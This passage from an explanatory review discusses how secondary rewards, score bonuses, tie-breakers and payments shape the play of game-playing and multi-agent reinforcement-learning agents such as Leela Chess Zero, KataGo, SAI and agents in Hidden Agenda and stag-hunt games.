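In chess, the equivalent of wasting points is wasting time. Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess, and its developers use the word "shuffling" for play that makes no progress in a won position. Shuffling can turn a win into a draw, because a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In a forum thread called *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match*, one user describes setups in which Leela starts the game and Stockfish, a conventional chess program, automatically takes over to finish it. In another thread, *Endgame analysis*, a user warns that Leela can throw away a win when it has many ways of winning. These are anecdotes, and neither user gives a count.

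In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) instead counted as mistakes only the moves that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that kept the win but delayed it by 20 moves counted as correct. They checked Leela's moves in nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, using *tablebases*, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. With a strong network and a short search, Leela made 714 mistakes in about 20.7 million positions, or one in 29,000.

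A program can therefore have a perfect record on this test and still never win, like an agent that keeps stepping up and down a column instead of walking to the exit. Haque and colleagues do not establish how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule. Its delays are well known, but these sources do not report how many games it has failed to win because of them.

### The opposition game

In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) write that slack moves can occasionally make an AlphaZero-style program lose its advantage. They give no figures for Go or chess, but they measured the problem in a game small enough for a perfect player to exist.

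In the *opposition game*, two chess kings start at opposite ends of a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. The players take turns moving their king one square in any direction. A player wins by reaching the far end or by capturing the other king. Each king can start on any of three squares, which makes nine starting positions, and the player who moves first can force a win from six of them. The game is a draw if neither player has won after 180 moves in total.

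Many positions have a fast win and a slow one. In one example, the best move wins in 11 moves, another wins in 15, and all the others lose. Schmidt and colleagues trained agents by self-play with four different rewards:

| Reward | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Win/loss | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |
| Hand-tuned | 1 for an immediate win, falling steadily to 0 at 180 moves, and the reverse for losses |
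| Rank | The share of recent training games with a worse outcome, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |
| Rank with bonus | The same, with an extra gap between the slowest loss and the slowest win |

Under the hand-tuned reward, the win in 11 moves is worth 1 − 11/180, or 0.94, and the win in 15 is worth 0.92.

After every 25 training games, the agent played an 18-game match against the perfect player, with two games from each starting position. Schmidt and colleagues scored the match with the hand-tuned reward. The agent's *demerits* were the number of points by which it fell short of perfect play. An agent that could lose every game immediately would get 18 demerits.

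The agents trained on wins and losses never reached zero demerits. Early on, they drew games they could have won because they kept choosing moves that preserved the win without bringing it closer, until the game timed out. Schmidt and colleagues describe a plateau at about 5 demerits where this happened. A draw in place of a quick win adds about 0.9 demerits, so the plateau corresponds to five or six wins lost to delay in an 18-game match.

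The agents trained on wins and losses eventually overcame this problem, but they still lost faster than necessary from losing positions. This second failure is less serious. It counts as a failure only because the match score, unlike the win/loss reward, gives credit for a long defence. Still, a long defence is useful against an opponent who might make a mistake.

The agents with the hand-tuned reward soon played perfectly, though they had the advantage of training on the formula that scored the matches. The agent with the plain rank reward started slowly because it had no earlier games to compare with, then learned quickly. Adding the bonus sped up early learning, but the agent with the bonus took some time to get past a plateau.

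### What a rank reward trades away

Ranks are attractive because the designer only has to order the outcomes, such as "any win beats any draw, and fast wins beat slow ones", and does not have to choose a weight. The program keeps a list of recent results and updates it during training. Its network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the number of moves until each kind of ending. The program then uses the latest list to convert these predictions into a reward.

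But ranking outcomes also assigns them weights. Suppose the first player won 60 of the last 100 games and lost 40. The slowest win ranks above only the 40 losses, so its reward is 2 × 0.40 − 1 = −0.2. The slowest loss gets almost the same reward, while the fastest win gets about 1 and the fastest loss −1. An agent will therefore give up a certain slow win for a gamble between the fastest win and the fastest loss if the gamble offers more than a 40% chance of winning.

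The bonus version reduces this problem. It treats each game as half of a two-game match, with the players switching sides, and gives full credit only to a player who wins both halves. A player who wins one half and has the better tie-breaker gets a fraction of the credit (0.5 in the experiment). In the same example, the slowest win is then worth about 0.10 and the slowest loss −0.40, and the gamble needs a 60% chance of winning. Taking that gamble is still a bad choice for a player who only wants to win. In the opposition game, where the only randomness is noise in training, the bonus version did not prevent perfect play. Schmidt and colleagues did not test larger games.

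### KataGo's score bonus

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gave the open-source program KataGo its bonus for the margin of victory to make it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. KataGo gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final lead in points, b is the width of the board, c is the weight, and x₀ is the lead at which the bonus is zero. The arctangent is steepest around x₀ and flattens out on both sides, so the bonus stays between −c and c. In the 19-day main training run, Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days and to 0.4 after that.

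Going from a certain loss to a certain win adds 2 to the reward, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. At a weight of 0.4 on a full 19×19 board, this gives the following exchange rates:

| Points above the centre | Bonus | Equivalent in winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.12 | 6 percentage points |
| 30 | 0.26 | 13 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.35 | 18 percentage points |

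KataGo would therefore give up as much as 6 percentage points of winning chance to score ten more points. The bonus is a trade-off because its weight is far above the limit for a pure tie-breaker. It works like a tie-breaker only once the game is decided, when the remaining moves hardly differ in winning chance.

At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead its network currently predicts. If x₀ stayed at zero, a program 40 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve, where one more point is worth only 0.12 percentage points of winning chance. Re-centring keeps that value at about 0.7 percentage points, so KataGo still gains from defending its points in a game it is winning easily.

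The curve flattens at both ends, which discourages KataGo from gambling on unlikely large gains. A certain gain of 2 points is worth 0.027, slightly more than a 10% chance of gaining 30 points, even though the gamble gains 3 points on average. The same applies to losses, so when the win is safe, KataGo does little to avoid a small chance of losing many points.

### Older tie-breakers in Go

Before neural networks, Go programs judged a position by running many *rollouts*, which are partly random games played out from that position. Replying to the announcement of KataGo on a computer-Go mailing list, Sheppard (2019) recalls that programs that maximised wins beat those that maximised points. Rollouts give every position some chance of a huge win, and an occasional huge win doesn't make up for many narrow losses. But the programs that counted only wins gave away points, and sometimes lost games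 unnecessarily.

Programmers tried two remedies. One was *dynamic komi*, which changes the komi inside the search whenever the program wins too many or too few of its rollouts, for example more than 60% or fewer than 40%. The other was to base 90% of each rollout's value on the result and 10% on an S-shaped function of the margin.

Sheppard regards KataGo's bonus as a version of the second remedy. KataGo's win term has a range of 2 and its score term a range of 0.8, so the score makes up 29% of the total range, compared with 10% in the second remedy.

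Sheppard also calls the method risk-averse, because its purpose is to keep points rather than to take risks for more. This is true when the curve is centred on zero. For a player 20 points ahead, a coin flip between gaining and losing 15 points would, at KataGo's weight, reduce expected utility by as much as a drop of 2 percentage points in winning chance. Re-centring removes this reduction, because the curve then rises on one side of the current lead exactly as much as it falls on the other.

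### KataGo since 2019

The weights of 0.5 and 0.4 come from the 2019 run, and later versions may use others. According to KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, later versions also adapt their play in handicap games, playing more aggressively or more safely as if they were stronger or weaker than their opponent. The file also sets KataGo to search less when it is almost certain to win, "for human-friendliness", and recommends switching this off for controlled matches. A shorter search can produce weaker moves, so not every careless move in a won game comes from the reward.

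Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo version 1.12.4 on Go endgames that a solver can work out exactly. White wins their starting puzzles by half a point, so it has no points to spare. KataGo played the solver from positions along the winning lines of nine such puzzles and kept the win 90.8% of the time. It always kept the win in a second set of easier positions. Many of its mistakes came in positions with several long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

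These mistakes lose the game only because the lead is half a point. A program leading by five points could lose one point and still win, which is the main practical reason to keep a lead. But Husna and Müller did not compare KataGo with a version that had no score bonus, so their result doesn't show whether the bonus helps.

### SAI's imaginary handicap

SAI gets larger margins without any reward for points. Its network estimates the chance of winning if the player received x extra points:

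P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the predicted lead, including komi, and β measures how certain that prediction is. If α is 10 and β is 1, the chance of winning is 99.995%. A slack move that wastes 3 points lowers it to 99.91%, a difference that a search can easily miss. If the program evaluates the position as if it had a handicap of 10 points, its chance is 50% before the slack move and about 5% after it, so the waste becomes obvious.

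The network learns α and β from wins and losses alone. During training, the program sometimes starts a new game from the middle of an old one, with the komi changed so that the position should be even. If one side keeps winning such games, the estimate of the lead was wrong.

The program averages its winning chance over a range of handicaps, and two settings, λ and μ, control the ends of that range. Each setting determines how far the handicap at its end moves the winning chance towards 50%, where 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 moves it all the way. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, the range runs from the real game to an imaginary even one. With λ = μ = 1, the program always plays as if the game were even and tries to win every point.

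Morandin and colleagues tried these settings with their three strongest networks. The table shows average results for White on a 9×9 board, with margins averaged over the games that White won:

| Setting | Wins against an equal opponent | Margin | Wins against a much weaker opponent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 57.3% | 13.6 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
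| λ = 1, μ = 0, only when the winning chance is above 70% | 64.3% | 15.3 | 95.8% | 21.3 |
| λ = μ = 1 | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Against the weaker opponent, the moderate setting more than doubled the margin and barely reduced the win rate. Against an equal opponent, it lowered the win rate by about 12 percentage points. Limiting it to games that White was already winning reduced that drop to about 5 points and increased the margin. With about 600 games behind each figure, the 5-point drop could be due to chance.

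The limit matters even more for Black, who starts at a slight disadvantage with this komi. When a program is behind, the imaginary handicap favours it, so it overestimates its chances. Against an equal opponent, Black's share of wins fell from 30.0% to 11.5% under the moderate setting and to 0.5% with λ = μ = 1. With the 70% limit, it was 32.0%.

### Preferring quick wins

Chess has no score, so programs that need a secondary objective use the length of the game. In May 2020, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a *moves-left head*, an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers planned to use it to steer the search toward shorter wins, "hopefully" with less shuffling. They also hoped that using it in training games would teach the network not to shuffle even without the extra output. The announcement gives no results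 because they had not yet trained such networks.

Unlike discounting, a separate prediction of game length lets the programmer decide when length should count, for example only when choosing between moves that are about equally likely to win.

A preference for quick wins helped most in a program that had to prove its wins. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a solver for Go puzzles in which one player has to save a group of stones from capture. A proof must contain an answer to every reply by the opponent. If the opponent has ten replies each time, a win that takes two moves longer can require a proof 100 times as large. AlphaZero is a poor guide for such a search because it treats all winning moves as equally good, however long the win takes.

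Their training method, *Faster to Life*, has the network predict the chance of winning within 1 move, within 2 moves, and so on up to 30. During training, the program must win within a certain number of moves, and it keeps adjusting this number so that its chance stays near 50%. Dynamic komi does much the same with points. Shih and colleagues combined the method with a search that skips parts of the board that don't affect the result:

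| Puzzles | Search | Solved without Faster to Life | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 board | Ordinary | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 7×7 board | Skips irrelevant areas | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 19×19 board | Ordinary | 0 of 106 | 6 of 106 |
| 19×19 board | Skips irrelevant areas | 36 of 106 | 68 of 106 |

The results on the small board are more convincing because the two networks differed only in the training method. On the large board, other researchers had trained the network without Faster to Life to play whole games of Go, while the network with it had trained on puzzles. These differences may explain some of the improvement from 36 to 68.

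### Whether margins cost wins

The usual objection to rewarding margins is that a program will risk a win to make it bigger. The clearest support comes from *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022), which trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board solely to maximise its lead in points. The program played sensibly but lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost the game as a result. It also avoided sacrificing a few stones for a better result later.

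After a similar number of training games, this program was about 1,500 points weaker than SAI on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. At that estimated gap, it would beat SAI less than once in 5,000 games. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to attribute to bad luck. However, the result is little evidence about the effect of a small bonus, because this program received no extra reward for winning.

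The opposite argument is that programs also lose games by ignoring margins. The best evidence is the timeouts in the opposition game, where agents had won positions but failed to win. Jane Street, Wu's employer, first announced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which reported that the score bonus sped up learning as far as the company had tested it. This is easy to confuse with another of Wu's findings, that KataGo learns faster if its network also has to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. After a loss, these predictions show which part of the board the network misjudged, which the result alone can't show. A designer can get this benefit without rewarding the score.

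Margins also matter when a program is losing. If every move leaves it with a winning chance near zero, the moves are almost tied, and a program rewarded only for winning may choose one that makes its position worse. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* credits the score bonus for KataGo's strong play in handicap games, where it starts far behind, and says that programs trained like AlphaZero play such games badly.

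Morandin and colleagues measured the effect in games where SAI gave a much weaker opponent two stones at the start. Two of their three networks won less than 5% of these games when they played only to win. With λ at 0.5, which made them overestimate their chances, these two won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network, which had done better to begin with, did not improve. Results with smaller handicaps were mixed. The gain depended on the opponent making mistakes. Against an equal opponent, the same setting lowered Black's share of wins from 30.0% to 22.5%.

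## Experiments with several learning agents

A program that learns Go by self-play has one opponent, whose interests are opposed to its own. With more players, or partly shared interests, repeating the same training can produce quite different patterns of play, because each agent adapts to what the others have learned so far. Several experiments measured how often this happens, and some added rewards to try to influence the outcome.

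### Three ways to win at Hidden Agenda

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) describes a game inspired by party games such as *Among Us*. Four crewmates collect fuel cells around a ship and deposit them in the middle. The fifth player, the impostor, looks like the others but can freeze crewmates with a short-range beam. All the players vote as soon as a crewmate witnesses a freezing, or after 200 steps without a vote. Anyone who gets at least half the votes is out of the game.

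The crewmates win by depositing enough fuel or by voting out the impostor. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. Each winner gets +4 and each loser −4, however the game was won, so this reward gives a crewmate no reason to prefer a win by fuel to a win by vote.

Kopparapu and colleagues trained five agents together for a billion steps. They did this ten times, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. In five runs, the impostor usually won by freezing crewmates. In three, the crewmates usually won by vote, and in the other two, they usually won by fuel.

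To help these agents during training, their networks also had to predict who the impostor was, and the part that estimates future reward could see everyone's role. Without this help, a more standard agent ended in the freezing pattern in all ten runs. If the help made no difference, a gap as large as ten runs against five would occur only about 3% of the time. In the runs where crewmates prevailed, they had learned to recognise the impostor early.

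Kopparapu and colleagues call the three patterns equilibria, but say they are basins of attraction of the learning process, not Nash equilibria. One team wins so efficiently that the other seldom gets the experience it needs to learn a counter-strategy. If the four crewmates acted as a single player, this would be a two-player game with opposed interests, and every Nash equilibrium would give the crew the same chance of winning. A pattern in which the impostor usually wins and one in which the crew usually wins couldn't then both be Nash equilibria. Crewmates who learn separately could still be stuck in a Nash equilibrium where none of them can do better by changing strategy alone, but nobody checked whether any player could gain by switching. So it isn't known whether the patterns are strict equilibria, tied equilibria or not equilibria at all.

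### The size of the fuel rewards

The agents also received rewards during the game. A crewmate got 0.25 for picking up a fuel cell, another 0.25 for depositing it, and −1 for being frozen. The impostor got 1 for each crewmate it froze.

A crewmate therefore earns 4 points for delivering eight cells, the same as for winning. Winning instead of losing is worth 8 points, so a crewmate should accept a drop of 6 percentage points in its chance of winning to deliver one more cell. For the impostor, one more freezing is worth a drop of 12.5 percentage points in its chance of winning. These rewards are far too large to be tie-breakers.

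The fuel rewards also favour winning by fuel over winning by voting out the impostor. The researchers tried versions in which the crew needs 32 or 40 cells. If the four crewmates share the work equally, each gets 4 or 5 points from fuel on top of the 4 for winning, while crewmates who vote out the impostor early get little more than the 4. Yet only two of the ten runs ended with wins by fuel. The researchers did not do a matching set of ten runs without the fuel rewards, so it is unclear whether the rewards caused those two results.

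Before the main experiment, Kopparapu and colleagues tried two values for each of seven settings, including fuel rewards of 0 and 0.25, with one run per combination. These runs can show that a pattern is possible under some setting, but they are a poor guide to the setting's effect. If patterns were as frequent as in the main experiment, where the runs split five, three and two, two runs with identical settings would end in different patterns about 62% of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²). Chance alone would therefore usually produce a difference between one run with fuel rewards and one without. Averaging over many combinations would help, but the paper doesn't break down the results by setting. The researchers were also looking for the settings that produced the most varied strategies, so other versions of the game may have fewer patterns.

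More recent work controls for luck better. In their neural-network tests, Shcherbinin and colleagues started every method from the same 25 sets of initial weights, so no method could look good just because it had better starting points.

### A tie at the start of training

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on a game small enough to work out by hand. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 0.5 each and the third gets −1. All choosing 0 and all choosing 1 are both strict equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops from 0 to −1.

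In 100 runs of self-play from scratch, 52 ended with the agent always choosing 0 and 48 with it always choosing 1. If the agent's copies choose 1 with probability p, the expected reward for choosing 1 exceeds that for choosing 0 by 2p − 1. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 therefore faces an exact tie, until random variation in the first few games leads it to favor one action. That action then has the higher expected reward, so the agent chooses it more often until it always does, which is a strict equilibrium.

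The copies do equally well in both equilibria, but the choice of equilibrium matters when the agent plays against others. Against two opponents who each choose 1 with probability 0.51, an agent that always chooses 1 gains about 0.01 per round, while one that always chooses 0 loses about 0.01. Against two opponents who always make the opposite choice, the agent loses one point every round.

Ge and colleagues started self-play from the opponents' own mixture, which puts slightly more weight on 1. Only 52 of 100 runs ended at 1. Adding a penalty for moving away from that mixture raised the number to 58 at most, which could still be luck. When the agent trained directly against the opponents instead of copies of itself, all 100 runs ended at 1.

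A small bonus for choosing 1 should have a large effect here, although Ge and colleagues did not test one. It would break the initial tie in favor of 1, and with enough games per update it would outweigh the random variation. Like the learning rates that Martucci and colleagues studied, it would affect which equilibrium the agents reach without removing the other one, which is strict and so survives a small bonus.

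Training that always reaches the same equilibrium doesn't necessarily produce a better strategy. In a second game with 30 players, every version of self-play reached the same equilibrium every time, and the resulting strategy lost an average of 12.67 points against the fixed opponents. Training directly against those opponents produced a strategy that gained 1 point.

### Changing the rewards temporarily

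In the stag hunt, learners tend to end up with the worse of two strict equilibria. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often this happens. In its version of the game, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter suffers a large loss and the other gets 3.

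If that loss is 5, a hunter does better by choosing the stag only when the partner chooses it with a probability above 6/7. If both hunters start below that threshold, policy gradient moves both towards hares. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one hunter starts above the threshold is 1 − (6/7)², or 27%, so at most 27% of runs end with the stag.

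| Loss for hunting the stag alone | Threshold for the partner's probability | Most runs that can end with the stag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 27% |
| 20 | 95% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 2% |

Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with ten seeds for each of several values of the loss. PPO seldom learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the loss grew.

Tang and colleagues' remedy, *reward randomisation*, is to replace all four payoffs with random numbers between −1 and 1 and train the hunters on the changed game. They do this several times, test the resulting strategies in the original game, and keep the best. They prove that N runs find the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, however large the loss for hunting alone. This bound is 92% for five runs and 99% for ten.

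Unlike a small secondary reward, this method discards the original payoffs entirely during the search. It works because the stag equilibrium is strict. Once both hunters choose the stag, either would lose 1 by switching, so they stay there when the original payoffs return. A temporary reward can't settle a tie this way. If gladiator 3 lost his bonus after training, the remaining reward wouldn't stop his choice from drifting.

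The method also worked in larger games, each run with three seeds. In *Monster-Hunt*, two agents on a small grid get 5 each for catching a monster together, 2 for eating an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. When apples gave no reward, the agents often learned to stand together and wait for the monster. Further training with the original rewards taught them to chase it together, which earns a higher total reward. In *Escalation*, two agents get 1 each for every step that they stand together on a lit square, and an agent left there alone gets a penalty that grows the longer they have cooperated. Removing the penalty during training was enough to produce the best strategy.

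The largest gain came in a two-player version of *Agar.io*, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. In the variant where losing mass carries no penalty, the standard methods scored 3.3 at best. Agents trained without a reward for eating each other scored 6.0 by the original rules, and 8.9 after further training with the original rewards. With a penalty for losing mass, the score rose only from 3.8 to 4.3. Tang and colleagues call the outcomes in these larger games approximate equilibria and don't test whether they are strict.

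### Gifts between hunters

Reward randomisation needs a designer who can change everyone's rewards. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) instead studies agents that can transfer rewards to each other. Two agents get 2 each for hunting together, and an agent gets 1 for gathering food alone. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version of the game. Along with either action, an agent may give its partner 10 points, which the giver loses.

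In a single round, an agent always does better by taking the same action without giving a gift. The game with gifts therefore has the same two pure equilibria as the game without them, and no agent gives a gift in either equilibrium. In the stag hunts, both equilibria are strict.

Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks (Q-learners that use a neural network) and ran each version 1,024 times. The table shows how often the agents reached the equilibrium with the highest total reward.

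| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, −10 for hunting alone | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag hunt, −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag hunt, −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds in a row, −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous, though even there about four in five runs ended with both agents gathering. In the safest version, gifts seemed to do slight harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, but a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

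A gift of 10 is five times the best payoff in the game, so this isn't a small reward either. Wang and colleagues also used exact policy gradients to calculate the effect of gifts from 1 to 20 points. Gifts of every size helped, and larger ones helped more. With Q-networks, larger gifts were needed in more dangerous games.

In the calculations with exact gradients, gifts can't help by reducing the partner's risk, which is the paper's explanation for the benefit. The gift an agent receives in a round doesn't depend on its own action in that round, so it adds the same amount to the value of every action and cancels out of the gradient, leaving only the effect of what the giver gives up.

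Suppose two agents each hunt 80% of the time and hunting alone gives −6. Hunting then earns an average of 0.4 and gathering earns 1, so ordinary policy gradient moves both agents towards gathering. If each agent also gives away 10 points half the time, its average reward falls by 5. Hunting without giving and gathering without giving are now both much better than average, and the gradient raises the preference for each in proportion to its probability. The preference for hunting without giving therefore rises at a rate of 1.95, compared with 0.55 for gathering without giving. By the time the agents stop giving, their preference for hunting is strong enough that both keep hunting. Throwing away the 10 points would have had the same effect as giving them to the partner.

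Q-networks don't weight their updates by probability in this way, so some other mechanism must explain the results in the table. A useful control would be an action that loses the agent 10 points and gives its partner nothing.

### Messages that nobody heeds

Ties are built into games in which agents can send messages. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker gets the same reward whatever it sends. If the speaker sends messages at random, the listener gains nothing by paying attention. Together these strategies form an equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that any game with free messages has such equilibria, because every equilibrium of the game without messages remains an equilibrium if players can send messages but ignore them. A training run that ends in babbling has therefore converged to the wrong equilibrium,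 and a better optimiser won't help.

The speaker and listener usually get the same reward, so the speaker, unlike gladiator 3, can't help one player at another's expense. But neither can gain by abandoning babbling unless the other does too.

Agents may fail to learn to communicate even when the speaker's messages are slightly informative. Suppose a listener knows there is a 60% chance that a treasure is on the left. A message that lowers this to 55% shouldn't change where the listener looks, so the speaker gets no reward for it. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) adds that entropy bonuses make this worse by pushing the speaker back towards random messages.

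Their solution was to add one training objective for speaking and another for listening. The speaking objective is based on

H(message) − H(message | what the speaker has seen)

where H is entropy. It is high when the speaker uses many different messages overall but chooses predictably in any given situation. A speaker that always sends A for one digit and B for another, equally common one scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that always sends A scores 0, as does one that picks at random. Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues aimed for a moderate amount of randomness in each situation instead of none.

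The listening objective measures how much a message changes the listener's action probabilities:

Σ_a |π(a | with messages) − π(a | without messages)|

A listener that goes left 60% of the time without a message and 90% of the time after hearing A scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Eccles and colleagues tested both objectives on two tasks. In the first, a speaker and a listener each see a handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 messages, and the listener has to name the sum of the digits. Without communication, the listener is right 10% of the time. In the second, *Treasure Hunt*, one agent can see treasure at the end of a tunnel but can't get to it, and has to guide another agent that can reach it. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the agents scored clearly more than they could without messages.

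| Added objective | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

An earlier method rewarded the speaker for influencing the listener. It worked in none of the 50 runs on the digit task and did not significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt. The message that most influences a given listener need not be related to what the speaker has seen.

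The objectives only get communication started. Most ways of satisfying them are useless for the task, so the shared reward has to select a useful one. A typical successful pair in Treasure Hunt reported on only one of the four tunnels, and the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time when the speaker sent the corresponding symbol. The objectives also don't determine what each message means. With 20 messages for ten digits, a listener may interpret two messages the same way, which creates a harmless tie between them for the speaker.

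A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the agents without added objectives seemed poorly set up, with little effort to make them work. If so, the 0% exaggerates the problem. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) also describes simulated learners that stopped babbling with no reward beyond the game's payoff. On its measure of welfare, the median was 0.986 for runs that started with babbling and 0.995 for runs that started with fully informative messages. When the learners' temperature fell very slowly to a very low value, they nearly always ended with fully informative messages. Whether babbling lasts therefore depends on the game and the learning rule. Babbling should be less stable when a listener can adjust its action slightly in response to a weak hint than when it must choose between left and right.

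More recent work rewards messages for being helpful as well as influential. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), language models play crewmates in a game based on *Among Us*. A listening objective trains them to predict who the impostor is. After each message, the speaker is rewarded for how far the other crewmates' beliefs have moved towards the true impostor. A speaker that persuades everyone of something false would earn the earlier influence reward but not this one. The trainer has to know who the impostor is to compute this reward, and the equivalent information is often impossible to get outside a game.

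Another option is to attach a small penalty to sending a message. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* argues that this can make informative messages the only outcome if the penalty differs between senders. If only a sender with good news finds a message worth the penalty, the choice to send one is itself informative. But a penalty that is the same for every sender would have the opposite effect while nobody is listening, because it turns the tie between messages into a strict preference for silence.

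Eccles and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agents' interests fully coincide. They warn that in other games, an agent that speaks informatively and listens readily is easier to exploit. In Hidden Agenda, for instance, an impostor would benefit from a crewmate that had learned to act on every message.

### When added rewards make play worse

An added reward can teach the wrong behaviour even when it sounds sensible. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) trained teams of three marines in the video game StarCraft. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the added reward was for damaging the enemy. Because the added reward gave no credit for staying alive, the marines learned to attack without protecting themselves and won about half their games. They did no better when the researchers added the two rewards together or gave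 them different weights. With only the reward for winning, they got too little feedback to learn a good strategy.

Keeping the rewards apart worked much better. In Yang and colleagues' method, each agent learns one policy for winning and another for doing damage, and all the policies learn from the same games. A controller chooses between the policies at every step and learns only from wins and losses. These teams won close to 100% of their games, as did teams trained with an earlier method that also gives each agent two policies. The damage reward was useful as a source of experience, and hurt performance only when it was part of what the agents were trying to maximise.

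This also removes the need to choose a weight, because the size of the damage reward no longer affects the controller's objective. However, it requires training several policies and a controller. The evidence comes from one map. The paper also doesn't report the weights used in the unsuccessful combination, so a smaller weight might have done better.

Sharing rewards can also lead to unexpected and perhaps unwanted behaviour. When Tang and colleagues gave both *Agar.io* players the same reward while keeping the bonus for eating each other, the smaller player rarely hunted and instead waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. This was a sensible way to maximise the shared reward, but it isn't what most people would mean by cooperation.

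### Varying the size of the added reward

The most direct test of a tie-breaker would train many agents at each of several bonus sizes, from well below the primary gap to well above it, and record both the outcome and the loss in primary reward. None of the 2025 or 2026 experiments described here does this. Yang and colleagues compare ways of combining rewards, and the experiment with gifts of 1 to 20 points dates from 2021 and concerns strict equilibria.

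The closest recent work is *DICE* (2026), which varies the strength, or temperature, of an entropy bonus in a coordination game with two pure equilibria and an unstable mixed one. It calculates the equilibria at each temperature instead of training agents. There are three equilibria below a temperature of about 0.261 and only one above it. The change is abrupt, so halving a bonus that is just large enough to leave one equilibrium brings back all three.

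Getting down to one equilibrium this way can be expensive. Suppose two players get 1 each if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. With an entropy bonus of strength T, a player whose partner chooses the first option with probability x chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/T))

Both players choosing at random (x = 0.5) is always a solution. Near that point, a small change in x changes the response by 1/(2T) times as much. Below T = 0.5, the response is larger than the change, so the players move away from random choice and towards one of two coordinated equilibria. At T = 0.5 and above, the bonus removes both coordinated equilibria, leaving only random choice. The players then match only half the time and get 0.5 each on average, whereas either coordinated equilibrium would give them nearly 1 each at low temperatures.

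## Experiments with payments to learning agents

A designer who can't rewrite an agent's reward may still be able to pay the agent. Economists call the payer the *principal* and the list of payments for each outcome a *contract*. The agent's own reward is the primary reward, and the payment is the secondary one. Unlike the bonuses described so far, the payment costs the principal money, so the principal wants to keep it as low as possible.

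Nothing makes a learning algorithm break ties in anyone's favour, but standard theory assumes that an indifferent agent does whatever suits the principal. Under this assumption, the principal only has to pay enough to create a tie. A principal who wants gladiator 4 to win would pay gladiator 3 nothing, since 3 is already indifferent, and rely on him to attack 5. Economists and computer scientists still commonly make this assumption, as in a proof in *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (2026).

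### The cheapest contract

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the assumption matters a great deal. An agent can work or rest. Working costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, while resting is free and succeeds 10% of the time. A success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal, who can see whether the agent succeeded but not whether it worked. If the principal pays b for each success, the agent expects 0.9b − 0.8 from working and 0.1b from resting, which are equal at b = 1.

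| Payment for success | Agent's gain from working instead of resting | Principal's profit if the agent works | Principal's profit if the agent rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | −0.008 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
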